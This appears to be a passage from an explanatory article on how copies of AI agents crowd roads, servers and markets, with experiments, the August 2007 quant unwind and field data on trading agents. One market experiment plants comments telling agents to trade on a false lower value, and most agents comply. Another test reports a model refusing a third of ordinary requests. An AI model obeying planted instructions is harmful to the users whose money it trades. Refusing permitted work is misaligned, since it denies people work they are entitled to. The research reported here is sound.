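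A developer can find the bias by counting how many agents participate, and correct it with a rule that uses the random digits at the end of the code. Neither step would help with the shared identifier, because the participation rate already looks right and every agent has the same digits. Those agents need separate inputs, especially in large groups, where correlation outweighs independent variation, as it does for total load. With a thousand agents, independent choices would reduce the average loss to about 0.0002, while a strict threshold rule applied to one shared code would leave it at 0.222.

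Telling agents to choose at random only partly stopped them from all making the same choice. In a later test, the researchers told each agent to participate with probability one third, "at random and independently of the other agents". Groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61% of the time with GPT-6 Sol and 69% with Gemini, compared with 18% and 40% for independent choices at the same participation rates. Given the same instruction but no identifier, GPT-6 Sol participated 3% of the time and Gemini never did.

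The label on the code mattered too. When the researchers presented the shared code as a record's identifier instead of the agent's, unanimity in GPT-6 Sol's groups fell to 59%, and Gemini mostly stopped participating. When each agent saw both its own identifier and a shared record identifier, it generally used its own, and the group did about as well as with private identifiers alone. This is encouraging for agents working on the same support ticket or message, as long as each also has its own code.

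Giving agents different numbers can make them act differently without producing a good division. When Ezaki and colleagues numbered the four agents from 1 to 4, GPT-6 Sol's agents participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, respectively. The researchers had expected nearly all of them to participate, since these numbers are tiny compared with the usual codes. No group was unanimous, but too many agents took part and the loss was 0.075. A rule that agent 1 participates and the others don't would have reduced it to 0.007.

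All of these were single decisions in small simulated groups, and the effect varied by model. With GPT-6 Luna, a shared identifier made only 33% of groups unanimous.

### Dividing eight targets between two copies

Agents that act repeatedly could in principle learn from their collisions. Yuan, Fang and colleagues tested this in *Theory of Scene* (2026) with DivvyBench, an environment in which two copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. On each step, both agents choose a target at the same time, without exchanging messages. They get nothing if they choose the same target in the competitive setting or different targets in the cooperative setting.

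At temperature zero, the agents never completed the competitive task with the coloured balls, whether their prompts were identical or labelled one agent the Leader and the other the Follower. The labels distinguished the agents but did not assign either one a particular ball. After each collision, both agents changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

At a temperature of 0.7, agents with these labels completed 41% of competitive episodes and 97% of cooperative ones across three kinds of scene. When each agent had to predict its partner's next choice before making its own, success rose to 73% in competitive episodes but fell to 87% in cooperative ones. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to match, but only about 30% of the time when they had to differ, and seeing the partner's earlier moves didn't improve them. An agent that predicts its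 own copy mostly repeats its own reasoning, so if both agents expect the other to take the red ball, both may switch to the blue one.

Showing one agent the list of targets in reverse order had a larger effect. Competitive success rose from 41% to 95% without any prediction, while cooperative success fell from 97% to zero because each agent tended to start at the top of its own list.

Yuan and colleagues got good results in both settings by telling the agents how to use their labels. Each agent first works out whether the targets call for matching or dividing, then derives a division of the whole job and takes the part that belongs to its role. For example, both agents can put the targets in alphabetical order and split the list between Leader and Follower. The researchers kept these instructions fixed and changed only the labels and the temperature, with the following success rates in the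 competitive setting:

| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

So one bit of information is enough to divide the work if the agents have a rule for using it. In the server task also, distinct numbers helped only the models that acted on them.

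Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness can't replace a distinction between the agents. They support this with a limit on how often agents can all choose different targets when they draw from the same probabilities. The first agent can choose anything. With K equally likely targets, the second avoids the first one's choice with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both earlier choices with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. For N agents, the chance that all the choices differ is at most

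(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Two agents facing eight targets can therefore choose differently at most 7/8 of the time. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they have to choose differently with eight, six, four and then two targets left, and the chance of that is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

But the agents in DivvyBench had ten steps, so they could waste six and still finish. Two identical agents choosing at random among the remaining targets would finish in time about 98% of the time. The unlabelled copies did so only 11% to 13% of the time at the higher temperatures, so most of their failures came from favouring the same targets. The experiment shows that raising the temperature is a poor way to randomise this model's choices, which is a narrower finding than the paper's conclusion.

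### What a developer can change

Angluin's obstacle is that deterministic copies with the same inputs and history must act alike. Better instructions or a more capable model cannot change that, because every copy would receive the improvement. The developer has to introduce a difference from outside, by giving each copy either its own random numbers or a different role.

Random choice can't guarantee an even split, and how much this matters depends on the resource. If ten agents choose at random among ten appointments that each take one person, they all pick different appointments only about once in 2,800 attempts, and on average three or four appointments go unused. If 10,000 agents choose at random between two equal servers, each server will almost always receive between 4,850 and 5,150 of them. Private randomness is therefore enough for a large service with a little spare capacity, but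 single appointments need someone to assign them.

The other obstacles in these experiments come from how current models make choices, and developers can remove much of the problem without changing the models. Ordinary software can draw a fresh random number for each copy and specify which numbers lead to which action, so the model doesn't have to find a source of randomness in its prompt. This also works across companies that don't communicate, because independent random numbers need no central list. Assigning roles does require a central list, because otherwise two companies could each name one of their agents "Leader" and those agents would again choose the same action.

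## How shared messages align agents on roads and servers

Private random numbers can spread copies out, but most of what an agent knows comes from sources that many other agents also use, such as traffic reports and status pages. Researchers often study the effects of such information with a congestion game. Each player chooses among shared resources, and how well a resource works for them depends only on how many players choose it. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by switching alone, though it can still be bad for the group.

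### Fifty commuters and two roads

Ezaki and colleagues set up a congestion game with two identical roads and 50 commuters, all of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. If n of the N commuters take a road, the trip on that road lasts

20 + 80n/N minutes.

An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, which is the best possible average. It is also an equilibrium, because a commuter who switched would be the 26th on the other road and take 61.6 minutes.

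Chance decided which road each agent took on the first day. On each of the next 59 days, every agent chose a road after reading the rules, its own trips over the last five days and a traffic broadcast. The prompt also asked it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The researchers compared four broadcasts, with ten groups of agents for each:

| Broadcast | Agents changing road each day | Agents taking the road that was emptier the day before | Average trip |
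|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 66% | 69% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 71% | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The same tip with a warning | 7% | 4% | 95 minutes |

The one-sentence warning was that many drivers would see the tip and switch, so the emptier road might become congested. Adding it lengthened the average trip by about half an hour.

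Even with no broadcast, the agents moved back and forth between the roads together. In one group, 29 agents were on the slower road on the second day and 21 were on the faster one. The next morning all 29 switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. After that, nearly the whole group changed roads every day. Everyone on a road has the same travel time, so the agents' own experience works as a shared signal.

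About 96% of the agents given the warning took the same road day after day. They seem to have expected the others to move to the emptier road, so they avoided it and it stayed empty. In one group, 89% of the reasons the agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although a model's stated reason may not reflect how it made its choice.

This pattern is not an equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched would be the fourth on the other road and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving almost 69 minutes. The researchers let all ten groups continue to day 100, and the pattern persisted in all of them.

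The tip without a warning worked best of the four, but if every agent had ignored it and tossed a coin, the average trip would have been 60.8 minutes.

### Steady bias and daily variation

Lost time on the two roads has two sources, which a short calculation can separate. Let f be the fraction of agents that take the road that was emptier the day before. They each travel for 20 + 80f minutes, and the others travel for 20 + 80(1 − f). The average over all agents on that day is 60 + 160(f − ½)². Averaged over many days, this becomes

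average trip = 60 + 160 × [(average f − ½)² + variance of f].

The first term in the square bracket measures bias, a steady tendency to choose or avoid the emptier road. The second measures how much the group's response varies from day to day.

With no broadcast, agents rushed to the emptier road, and this bias caused 34.1 of the 34.2 minutes lost. Under the warning, they avoided the emptier road, and bias again caused nearly all of the loss. When travel times were reported, bias caused about six minutes of loss and variation about five. The bare tip left almost no bias, and variation caused most of the loss.

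Warning only some of the agents can help, because two opposite biases can cancel out. Agents that saw the travel times took the emptier road about 70% of the time, while agents that saw the warning took it about 4% of the time. If these rates held, a group with 30% of its agents warned would split evenly on average. Ezaki and colleagues tried this with groups of 20, showing the travel times to the agents they didn't warn. The average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all of them warned. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) studies this kind of steering more generally, with an operator who knows more than the drivers about road conditions and chooses what to reveal.

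Agents also responded at once when the broadcast changed. On day 31 of some runs, the researchers replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times. That morning, at least 96% of the agents chose the road that had been nearly empty, so the congestion moved there. Over the following days, the agents split more evenly between the roads, and trip times fell to between 67 and 74 minutes. When the researchers switched from travel times to the warning, no agent chose the recommended road on the first day.

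More information did not reliably shorten trips. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes. But adding them to the bare tip lengthened it from 64 to 80, because too many agents then followed the tip.

### Other models and other wordings

The researchers repeated the comparison between the tip and the warning with other models and with step-by-step reasoning switched on. These are averages of five groups each, so the first row differs slightly from the results above:

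| Model and setting | Tip | Tip with warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning effort | 67 minutes | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning effort | 62 minutes | 75 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 minutes | 78 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna, default reasoning | 92 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 minutes | 88 minutes |
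| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 minutes | 83 minutes |

The warning lengthened the average trip in every row except the one for GPT-6 Luna with its default reasoning, where the agents crowded onto one road under the tip alone. Reasoning reduced crowding in GPT-5.4 mini but increased it in GPT-6 Luna, so it does not reliably reduce crowding.

Claude and Gemini agents already tended to avoid the recommended road, and the warning made them avoid it more. About a quarter followed the tip when it came without the warning, and 13% followed it with the warning. The extra bias added 11 to 13 minutes, but their response also became steadier, which offset much of that increase. No Claude or Gemini group converged on a single road as completely as GPT-5.4 mini did.

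The warning's wording also affected travel times. With GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger version raised the average trip to almost 100 minutes, while two paraphrases of the original gave averages of 83 and about 95 minutes.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game in groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and six saw the tip with the warning. The average trip was 62 minutes under both broadcasts, about what coin tosses would produce. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

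People reached this balance with a mix of habits. Some regularly followed the tip, others regularly avoided it, and most kept the same habit throughout the game. The GPT agents differed from each other about as much as copies of one random policy would. These results fit the idea that varied habits keep a group balanced, but the experiment did not test that idea directly. The comparison may also make the agents look worse than they are, because only the agents were instructed to anticipate other drivers.

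Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents, all under the tip with the warning. The participants knew that some players were AI agents but not how many. Eight groups played with each mix:

| Agents among 20 players | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
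| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

With 15 agents in the group, 91% of people's choices were for the road that the agents avoided. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the formula gives trips of 80 and 40 minutes, which is close to what happened. People adapted without knowing how many agents there were. Their average guess of the share of agents was between 63% and 69% in all three mixes, while the true share ranged from 25% to 75%.

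People's choices therefore relieved most of the congestion that the agents would have caused among themselves, but the agents got little of the benefit. If this happened outside the laboratory, someone who delegated the choice to an agent would travel for almost twice as long as someone who chose for themselves, and the group average of 71 minutes would not show the difference. The researchers have not tested this with real users. The groups that needed more people also filled first, so people joined the different mixes at different times. Even so, the gap between people and agents was large in all eight groups with 15 agents.

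### Two servers after an outage

The server task comes from a study of what agents do when a failed service recovers. Ezaki and colleagues gave each of 16 agents one job and four rounds to submit it to either of two servers. The larger server was down for the first two rounds and could then process six jobs per round, while the smaller one could process two jobs per round throughout. A shared status report was always two rounds out of date, so it listed the larger server as unavailable in all four rounds.

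The researchers scripted the first three rounds so they could study the last decision separately. This left nine jobs and one round, as in the task described earlier. Some groups then saw an accurate record that the larger server had just completed a request, and each agent had good reason to act on it. In groups of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, seeing the record raised the average number of jobs completed in that round from 2.12 to 6.00.

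Every GPT-6.1 Sol agent that saw the record chose the larger server. As on the roads, this is not an equilibrium. If eight agents choose the larger server, the ninth would have a six-in-nine chance of success there but would be certain to succeed at the smaller one.

After seeing the record, none of the five models in the main comparison completed as many as 7.4 jobs, the average for choosing servers at random with well-chosen probabilities. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also sent almost every request to the larger server and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent too many requests to the smaller server, about two thirds of them, and completed 4.88 jobs.

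In another test, the larger server recovered with capacity for only three jobs. The accurate record reduced the number of jobs GPT-6 Luna completed from 4.71 to 3.75, because 91% of its agents chose that server, which could serve only a third of them.

Private numbers relieved the crowding in two models. The comparison of shared and private numbers described earlier used this last round, after every group had seen the record of success, and it also included groups without a number:

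| Jobs completed, out of a possible eight | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

GPT-6.1 Sol appears to have applied a threshold to its number, as GPT-6 Sol did with identifiers. In an earlier test, it never chose the smaller server when its number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was 0.7 or higher. Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number, so its result of 5.71 jobs can't show whether numbers would help it.

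Telling agents how many others were competing did not solve the problem. Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose the larger server every time. For GPT-6 Luna, knowing the count raised the share choosing the larger server from 71% to 92% with one status report layout and lowered it from 100% to 80% with another.

A shared report can also make agents switch back and forth together, as they did on the roads. In a version with no outage, GPT-6 Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. All 16 agents chose the larger server first. The ten it rejected all switched to the smaller one, and the eight that still had jobs then all switched back. When these counts were hidden, rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again, and the group finished its jobs sooner.

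After an outage, however, the counts helped agents by giving them an early sign that the larger server was working again. In one test with an outage, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 20% of their deadlines when they could see the counts and 74% when they couldn't.

### The format of a description

Two messages with the same content can have different effects because of how they present it. Ezaki and colleagues tested this with 17 agents at random positions on a circle. At each of 100 steps, an agent read a description of the others' positions relative to its own and chose to move forward, move back or stay. Nobody asked the agents to gather. The description was either six numbers that summarised the positions or a histogram that divided the circle into 24 parts and gave the share of agents in each. Two versions of the histogram gave the same shares but labelled the parts differently.

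The researchers ran six groups with each description at each of two step sizes. GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered at one point in every group that read the numerical summary and in no group that read a histogram. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did the reverse at the larger step size, gathering in every group that read a histogram and in none that read the summary. Their results were less clear at the smaller step size, where two of six groups gathered with one histogram, five of six with the other, and none with the summary.

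Groups that behave differently also see different positions later, so the researchers froze 48 sets of positions and showed each one in all three formats. They measured how much the probabilities of the three moves changed, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. For GPT-5.4 mini, changing the format moved the probabilities by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.09 when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The probabilities differed by 0.29 between the two histograms, although both gave the same shares. Adding irrelevant text to the numerical summary moved the probabilities more, by 0.41.

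If positions on the circle were the times at which agents run a daily job, a group that gathered would send a service its whole day's load at once. The circle itself has no capacity limit, and the agents had no task they could fail. It is unclear whether layout alone can make a group gather, because the summary leaves out detail that the histograms contain, and the researchers did not run whole groups on descriptions that differed only in layout.

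Format also matters when agents choose routes. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, described past rounds of a routing game to identical agents in eight ways. Agents behaved more steadily and came closer to equilibrium when they read a summary instead of a full transcript. They also did so when told how much better the best route would have been, instead of only their own result, and when shown less about other agents' choices. Coming closer to equilibrium doesn't always reduce congestion, though. The game's road network shows Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's trip longer at equilibrium.

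### When drivers learn about another road

Information can lengthen drivers' trips, just as a new road can. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) showed that when drivers each know only some of the roads, those who learn about another one can end up with longer trips.

In one of their examples, rescaled here to minutes and thousands of drivers, everyone travels between the same two towns. They can take a highway or go through a junction, which has two roads leading to it and two leading on from it. With x thousand drivers on a road, the times are:

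| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| A, to the junction | 5x |
| B, to the junction | 7.5 + 10x |
| C, from the junction | 13.3x |
| D, from the junction | 20 |
| Highway | 10x |

One group of 3,250 drivers knows about B, C and the highway, and another group of 1,000 knows about A, D and the highway. At equilibrium, 750 drivers from the larger group take B and C, the other 2,500 take the highway, and the smaller group takes A and D. Every trip lasts 25 minutes.

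A navigation app then shows road A to the larger group. Those who go through the junction switch from B to A, and others leave the highway to join them. The extra traffic slows A, and the smaller group moves to the highway. At the new equilibrium, 1,500 drivers take A and C while 2,750 use the highway, and every trip takes 27.5 minutes. All drivers are worse off, including those who received the information.

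Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a network is safe from this paradox if it consists of one or more sections joined end to end, and within each section every route includes a road that no other route uses. In any other network, some combination of travel times and what drivers know produces the paradox. Few real road networks meet the condition, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that route guidance could make traffic worse in practice.

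Two parallel roads meet the condition, so the paradox can't explain the crowding in the two-road experiment. The theory also assumes that drivers settle into an equilibrium, which on two identical roads is an even split. The agents under the warning stayed far from that split for 100 days. They lost time because they passed up a much faster road, whereas in the paradox the layout of the roads slows drivers even when every driver chooses well. On a real network, both problems could slow agents down.

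### How much is the signal and how much the model

In the two-road experiment, the broadcast message affected travel time about as much as the model did. With GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, the average trip ranged from 64 to 96 minutes depending on the message. Under the bare tip, it ranged from 62 to 92 minutes depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

The server task with private numbers gives the clearest evidence about the signal, because only the grouping of the prompts changed. This made a difference for GPT-6.1 Sol but not for Claude Haiku 5.5, so a signal's effect depends on the model.

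Agents can also crowd onto the same server when their shared prompt is the only thing linking their choices. Ezaki and colleagues estimated how often a model chose each server for a given prompt, then used those rates to predict how many jobs a group would complete if its members chose independently. Where the choices varied at all, the predictions were off by only 0.06 jobs on average. The groups lost jobs because the shared prompt made every agent far too likely to choose the same server.

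*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that knowing they are copies helps two agents choose the same action but gives them no way to settle on different ones. This knowledge therefore doesn't help agents spread out across roads or servers.

A mixture of models might do better, but the results for single models suggest that it would balance the roads only if some models favoured the emptier road while others avoided it. Under the warning, 4% of GPT-5.4 mini agents took the emptier road, compared with 13% of Claude and Gemini agents. If a group had equal numbers of all three and each model kept its usual response, about 10% would take that road. The average trip would then be at least 86 minutes, compared with averages of 83 to 95 minutes for groups of a single model.

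## Crowded trades and AI traders

A financial market can also absorb only so much trading at once, but reaching that limit moves the price rather than shutting traders out. The more shares traders sell in a short time, the lower the price they have to accept, an effect known as price impact. In a crowded trade, one investor's sale therefore reduces the value of what all the others hold, and some of them may then have to sell too.

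### A forced sale at eight-to-one leverage

The best-studied case involves market-neutral hedge funds. Such a fund buys shares it expects to do well (its long positions). It also borrows and sells an equal value of shares it expects to do badly (its short positions), which it must later buy back. A general rise or fall in the market roughly cancels out, and the fund profits if its long positions do better than its short ones. The profit per dollar is small, so funds borrow to hold larger positions. Leverage here means the total of long and short positions divided by the fund's own capital. A fund with $25 million of capital, $100 million of long positions and $100 million of short positions has leverage of eight to one.

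Suppose another fund with similar positions suddenly needs cash. It sells its long positions, pushing their prices down, and buys back its short positions, pushing theirs up. If prices move by 1%, the first fund's long positions fall to $99 million and the shares it owes rise to $101 million. The fund has lost $2 million, or 8% of its capital, and its leverage is now 200/23, or 8.7. If its lender allows leverage of no more than eight, the fund has to close $16 million of positions. In general, a fund at its leverage limit L has to close a fraction Lx of its positions when they move against it by a fraction x.

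Its trades push prices further in the same direction. Suppose many identical funds all respond in this way, and every $2 million of positions that each one closes moves prices by another 0.1%. Each fund then goes through the following rounds:

| Round | Price move | Loss | Capital left | Positions to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | $2.0 million | $23.0 million | $16.0 million |
| 2 | 0.80% | $1.5 million | $21.5 million | $11.8 million |
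| 3 | 0.59% | $1.0 million | $20.5 million | $8.1 million |
| All rounds together | 3.5% | $6.2 million | $18.8 million | $50 million |

Each fund follows a sensible limit, but together the limits turn a 1% move into a 3.5% move, which costs each fund a quarter of its capital. With the same positions and two-to-one leverage, the total move would be about 1.25% and each fund would lose 2.5% of its capital.

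### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several successful hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered record losses. The press reported that they had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month. The funds belonged to competing firms, which had each written their own programs and kept them secret.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy and used its returns as a gauge. Their data were the daily prices of US shares from January 1995 to August 2007, covering about 3,700 companies in the last year. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better:

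position in a share = −(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday)/N,

where N is the number of shares. The strategy makes money when prices partly reverse and loses money when they keep moving in the same direction, as they do during a long sell-off. In the worst week its returns were:

| Date in August 2007 | Leverage 2:1 | Leverage 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
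| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo chose eight-to-one leverage because the strategy had become much less profitable, partly through competition. Its average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, so a fund that wanted to earn as much as in 1998 needed positions almost four times as large. At that leverage, the strategy lost over a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that kept its positions until Friday's close and reset them to the same size each day would have lost less than 2% over the week. But many funds had probably cut their positions by then, which added to the losses and made them miss part of the rebound.

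Khandani and Lo inferred from this pattern that at least one large market-neutral portfolio had been sold off in a hurry, and that funds with similar positions had then cut theirs. The main US share index rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general market fall can't explain the first losses. The rebound also suggests that the sellers needed cash and weren't reacting to bad news about the companies, since bad news would have kept prices down.

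For comparison, they ran the strategy through August 1998, when a Russian default caused a crisis at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and reported no sign of stress. The contrast with 2007 is weaker than they suggest, because their own figures show a loss of 1.62% on 31 August 1998 and a gain of 6.59% the next day, larger than the 2007 rebound.

Separate programs could hold similar positions because their designers studied the same historical data and found the same patterns. Many firms also bought the same commercial software for measuring risk. In this account, shared data, methods and borrowing limits were enough to cause crowding without shared code.

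Khandani and Lo (2011), in a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, dated the selling more precisely. They used records of about 805 million trades from July to September 2007 to simulate a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell and profits from small price reversals. Every few minutes, the simulated trader bought the shares that had just fallen most and sold short those that had risen most. Its losses marked the times when selling pressure overwhelmed the usual reversals.

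The simulation pointed to a short unwind on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market open until 1 p.m. The earlier study had dated the start to Tuesday, and its daily strategy had made money on Monday. The finer data changed the date of the event but not the proposed cause.

The market was also becoming less able to absorb trades. Khandani and Lo estimate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a share's price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. Some hedge funds had been acting as market makers but, unlike the exchanges' official market makers, had no duty to continue. The paper's summary dates their withdrawal from 8 August, but its detailed analysis puts the sudden rise in price impact on 10 August. Traders who stayed did well, as positions that the daily strategy opened on 8 or 9 August and held for five days gained more than 8% without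 extra leverage.

Khandani and Lo call their conclusions "indirect, tentative, and speculative" because they had no records from the funds or their lenders. They also offer an alternative explanation in which nobody was forced to sell at first. Several managers, worried about losses in mortgage markets, could each have decided to reduce leverage in early August without knowing how many others held the same positions. This version is closer to the danger with AI agents, because it requires only that many separate, prudent decisions coincide.

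### Seven models and 64 scenarios

Lo has since studied whether language models would make trades more alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, he, Jillian Ross and three colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five responses from each model to each scenario and removed the part of each average that the price gap explained, because trading on the gap pushes the price towards the true value. They measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

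The remainders matched more closely when the two models were more capable, whether capability was scored by users' preferences (t = 3.94) or by exam-style questions (t = 4.88). A t-value above about 2 usually counts as statistically significant. Whether the two models came from the same developer made no significant difference (p = 0.39 and p = 0.28). The researchers conclude that using models from more developers would not address the main source of the correlation.

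As with total load, correlation limits how far the traders' errors can cancel out. If each trader's remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between two traders is ρ, the variance of the average remainder never falls below ρσ², however many traders join. In the panel, σ² was 0.021 and this floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Averaging over ten such models would give a variance of about 0.011, which is close to the floor. With an unlimited number of models, the standard deviation would be only about 31% lower than for a single model.

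The t-values overstate the evidence that capability causes the similarity. The 21 pairs come from seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can shift more than a quarter of the data. The remainder also includes reasonable responses to price trends and analysts' views, and more capable models may match because they use this information more consistently. Averaging five responses also removes some of each model's random variation, so the models look more alike than they would when placing single orders.

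The result about developers is weaker still. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four developers, and any seven of them include only three same-developer pairs. With so few pairs, the experiment could easily miss a real effect. It also never compared two copies of the same model, so it can't show whether copies trade more alike than models from different developers.

### When agreement helps

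Ross and her colleagues then built a simulated market in which language-model agents traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. All agents in a run used the same model and received a noisy estimate of the true value. As these agents replaced more of the random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value on average, but the paper also reports greater instability at the peaks.

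Similar agreement overloaded the recovered server in the earlier experiment, because being right about the server did not add capacity. Agreement on accurate information can be useful in a market, where prices respond to demand. When many traders correctly see that a share priced at 100 is worth 120, their purchases raise the price, which removes the reason to buy more.

How useful it is depends on how strongly prices respond. In the simulation, the price changes each round by δ times the average number of shares that traders buy, counting sales as negative. If every trader buys λ shares for each dollar of gap between the true value and the price, then

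next gap = (1 − δλ) × current gap.

With δλ = 0.5, a gap of 20 shrinks to 10 and then to 5. With δλ = 1.5, the price overshoots and the gap becomes −10 and then 5, but the market still settles. With δλ = 2.5, the gap grows from 20 to −30 and then to 45. Identical traders with the same correct information can therefore make prices swing more and more widely in a thin market, where each order moves the price a lot. In the simulation, however, stronger responses reduced the error. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had a λ of about 1.51 and left an average error of 1.33, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a λ of about 1.15 and left an error of 2.10.

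A lower price normally attracts buyers, which limits the fall, as seems to have happened on 10 August 2007. Leverage can reverse this correction because a lower price also forces indebted holders to sell. Market makers can then withdraw, so the market's capacity may shrink when traders most need it.

False information had a much larger effect. In other runs, every agent read eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate of true value was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order the agents placed moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments the share fell to 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for a Gemini model.

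The hostile comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so a market of obedient agents would push the price well below the true value almost by design. The experiment therefore tests whether models follow planted instructions more than how they judge bad news. The researchers ran each hostile setting only three times, and each setting with accurate information five times. They changed the share of language-model traders but did not test the effect of the total number of traders. Their price rule can't show that effect directly because it uses the average order, so a thousand identical agents move the price no more than ten do.

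Song, in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, separated the effect of shared documents from that of shared prices. The agents saw the same cryptocurrency prices and could not communicate, while Song varied how many of their background documents were the same. The average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 when they shared no documents to 0.41 when they shared all of them. Shared prices alone therefore produced little agreement. The agents traded against historical records, so their orders could not affect the price.

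### Agents trading real money

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on language-model agents in finance, found no studies of how large numbers of these agents affect a market. The closest field record is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), from a laboratory that runs trading agents. It followed 3,505 accounts that users had funded with real cryptocurrency, each with an agent running on the same model, Qwen3-235B. For 21 days in February and March 2026, the agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose prices depend almost entirely on popularity. Each agent could buy, sell or wait about every five minutes, within limits its user set on factors such as risk and trade size.

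On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour, and purchases peaked at 441 in one minute. This is clear crowding, though more than half of the accounts did not buy. Of the 908 accounts that had bought the token on its launch day, 82 still held it when the researchers checked, and 89% of those had lost money on it.

Some of the other figures are harder to interpret. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. But the agents made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, so ten sales in that time would be ordinary if the count covers all tokens together. For the same reason, it means little that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buyers and sellers. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale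 where 1 means that both hold the same tokens. However, the contest regularly eliminated the weakest token, and having fewer tokens to choose from would increase the overlap by itself.

The study has no comparison group on another model, so it can't show how much of the crowding came from using one model. A shared display can also matter, as it did for a second group of agents from the same laboratory, which mostly traded with pretend money at live prices. These agents saw a list of nine assets: the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most heavily traded. The listed assets attracted 46.5% of new positions, compared with 8.9% if agents had chosen at random. Agents picked the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was in a similar market position but was not listed.

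Shared settings also concentrated the losses. Agents that followed price trends and traded at the highest frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. In a liquidation, the trading system closes a position because its losses have used up the money backing it. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. If accounts like the highest-frequency ones traded large sums of real money, their liquidations could be the forced sales that start an unwind.

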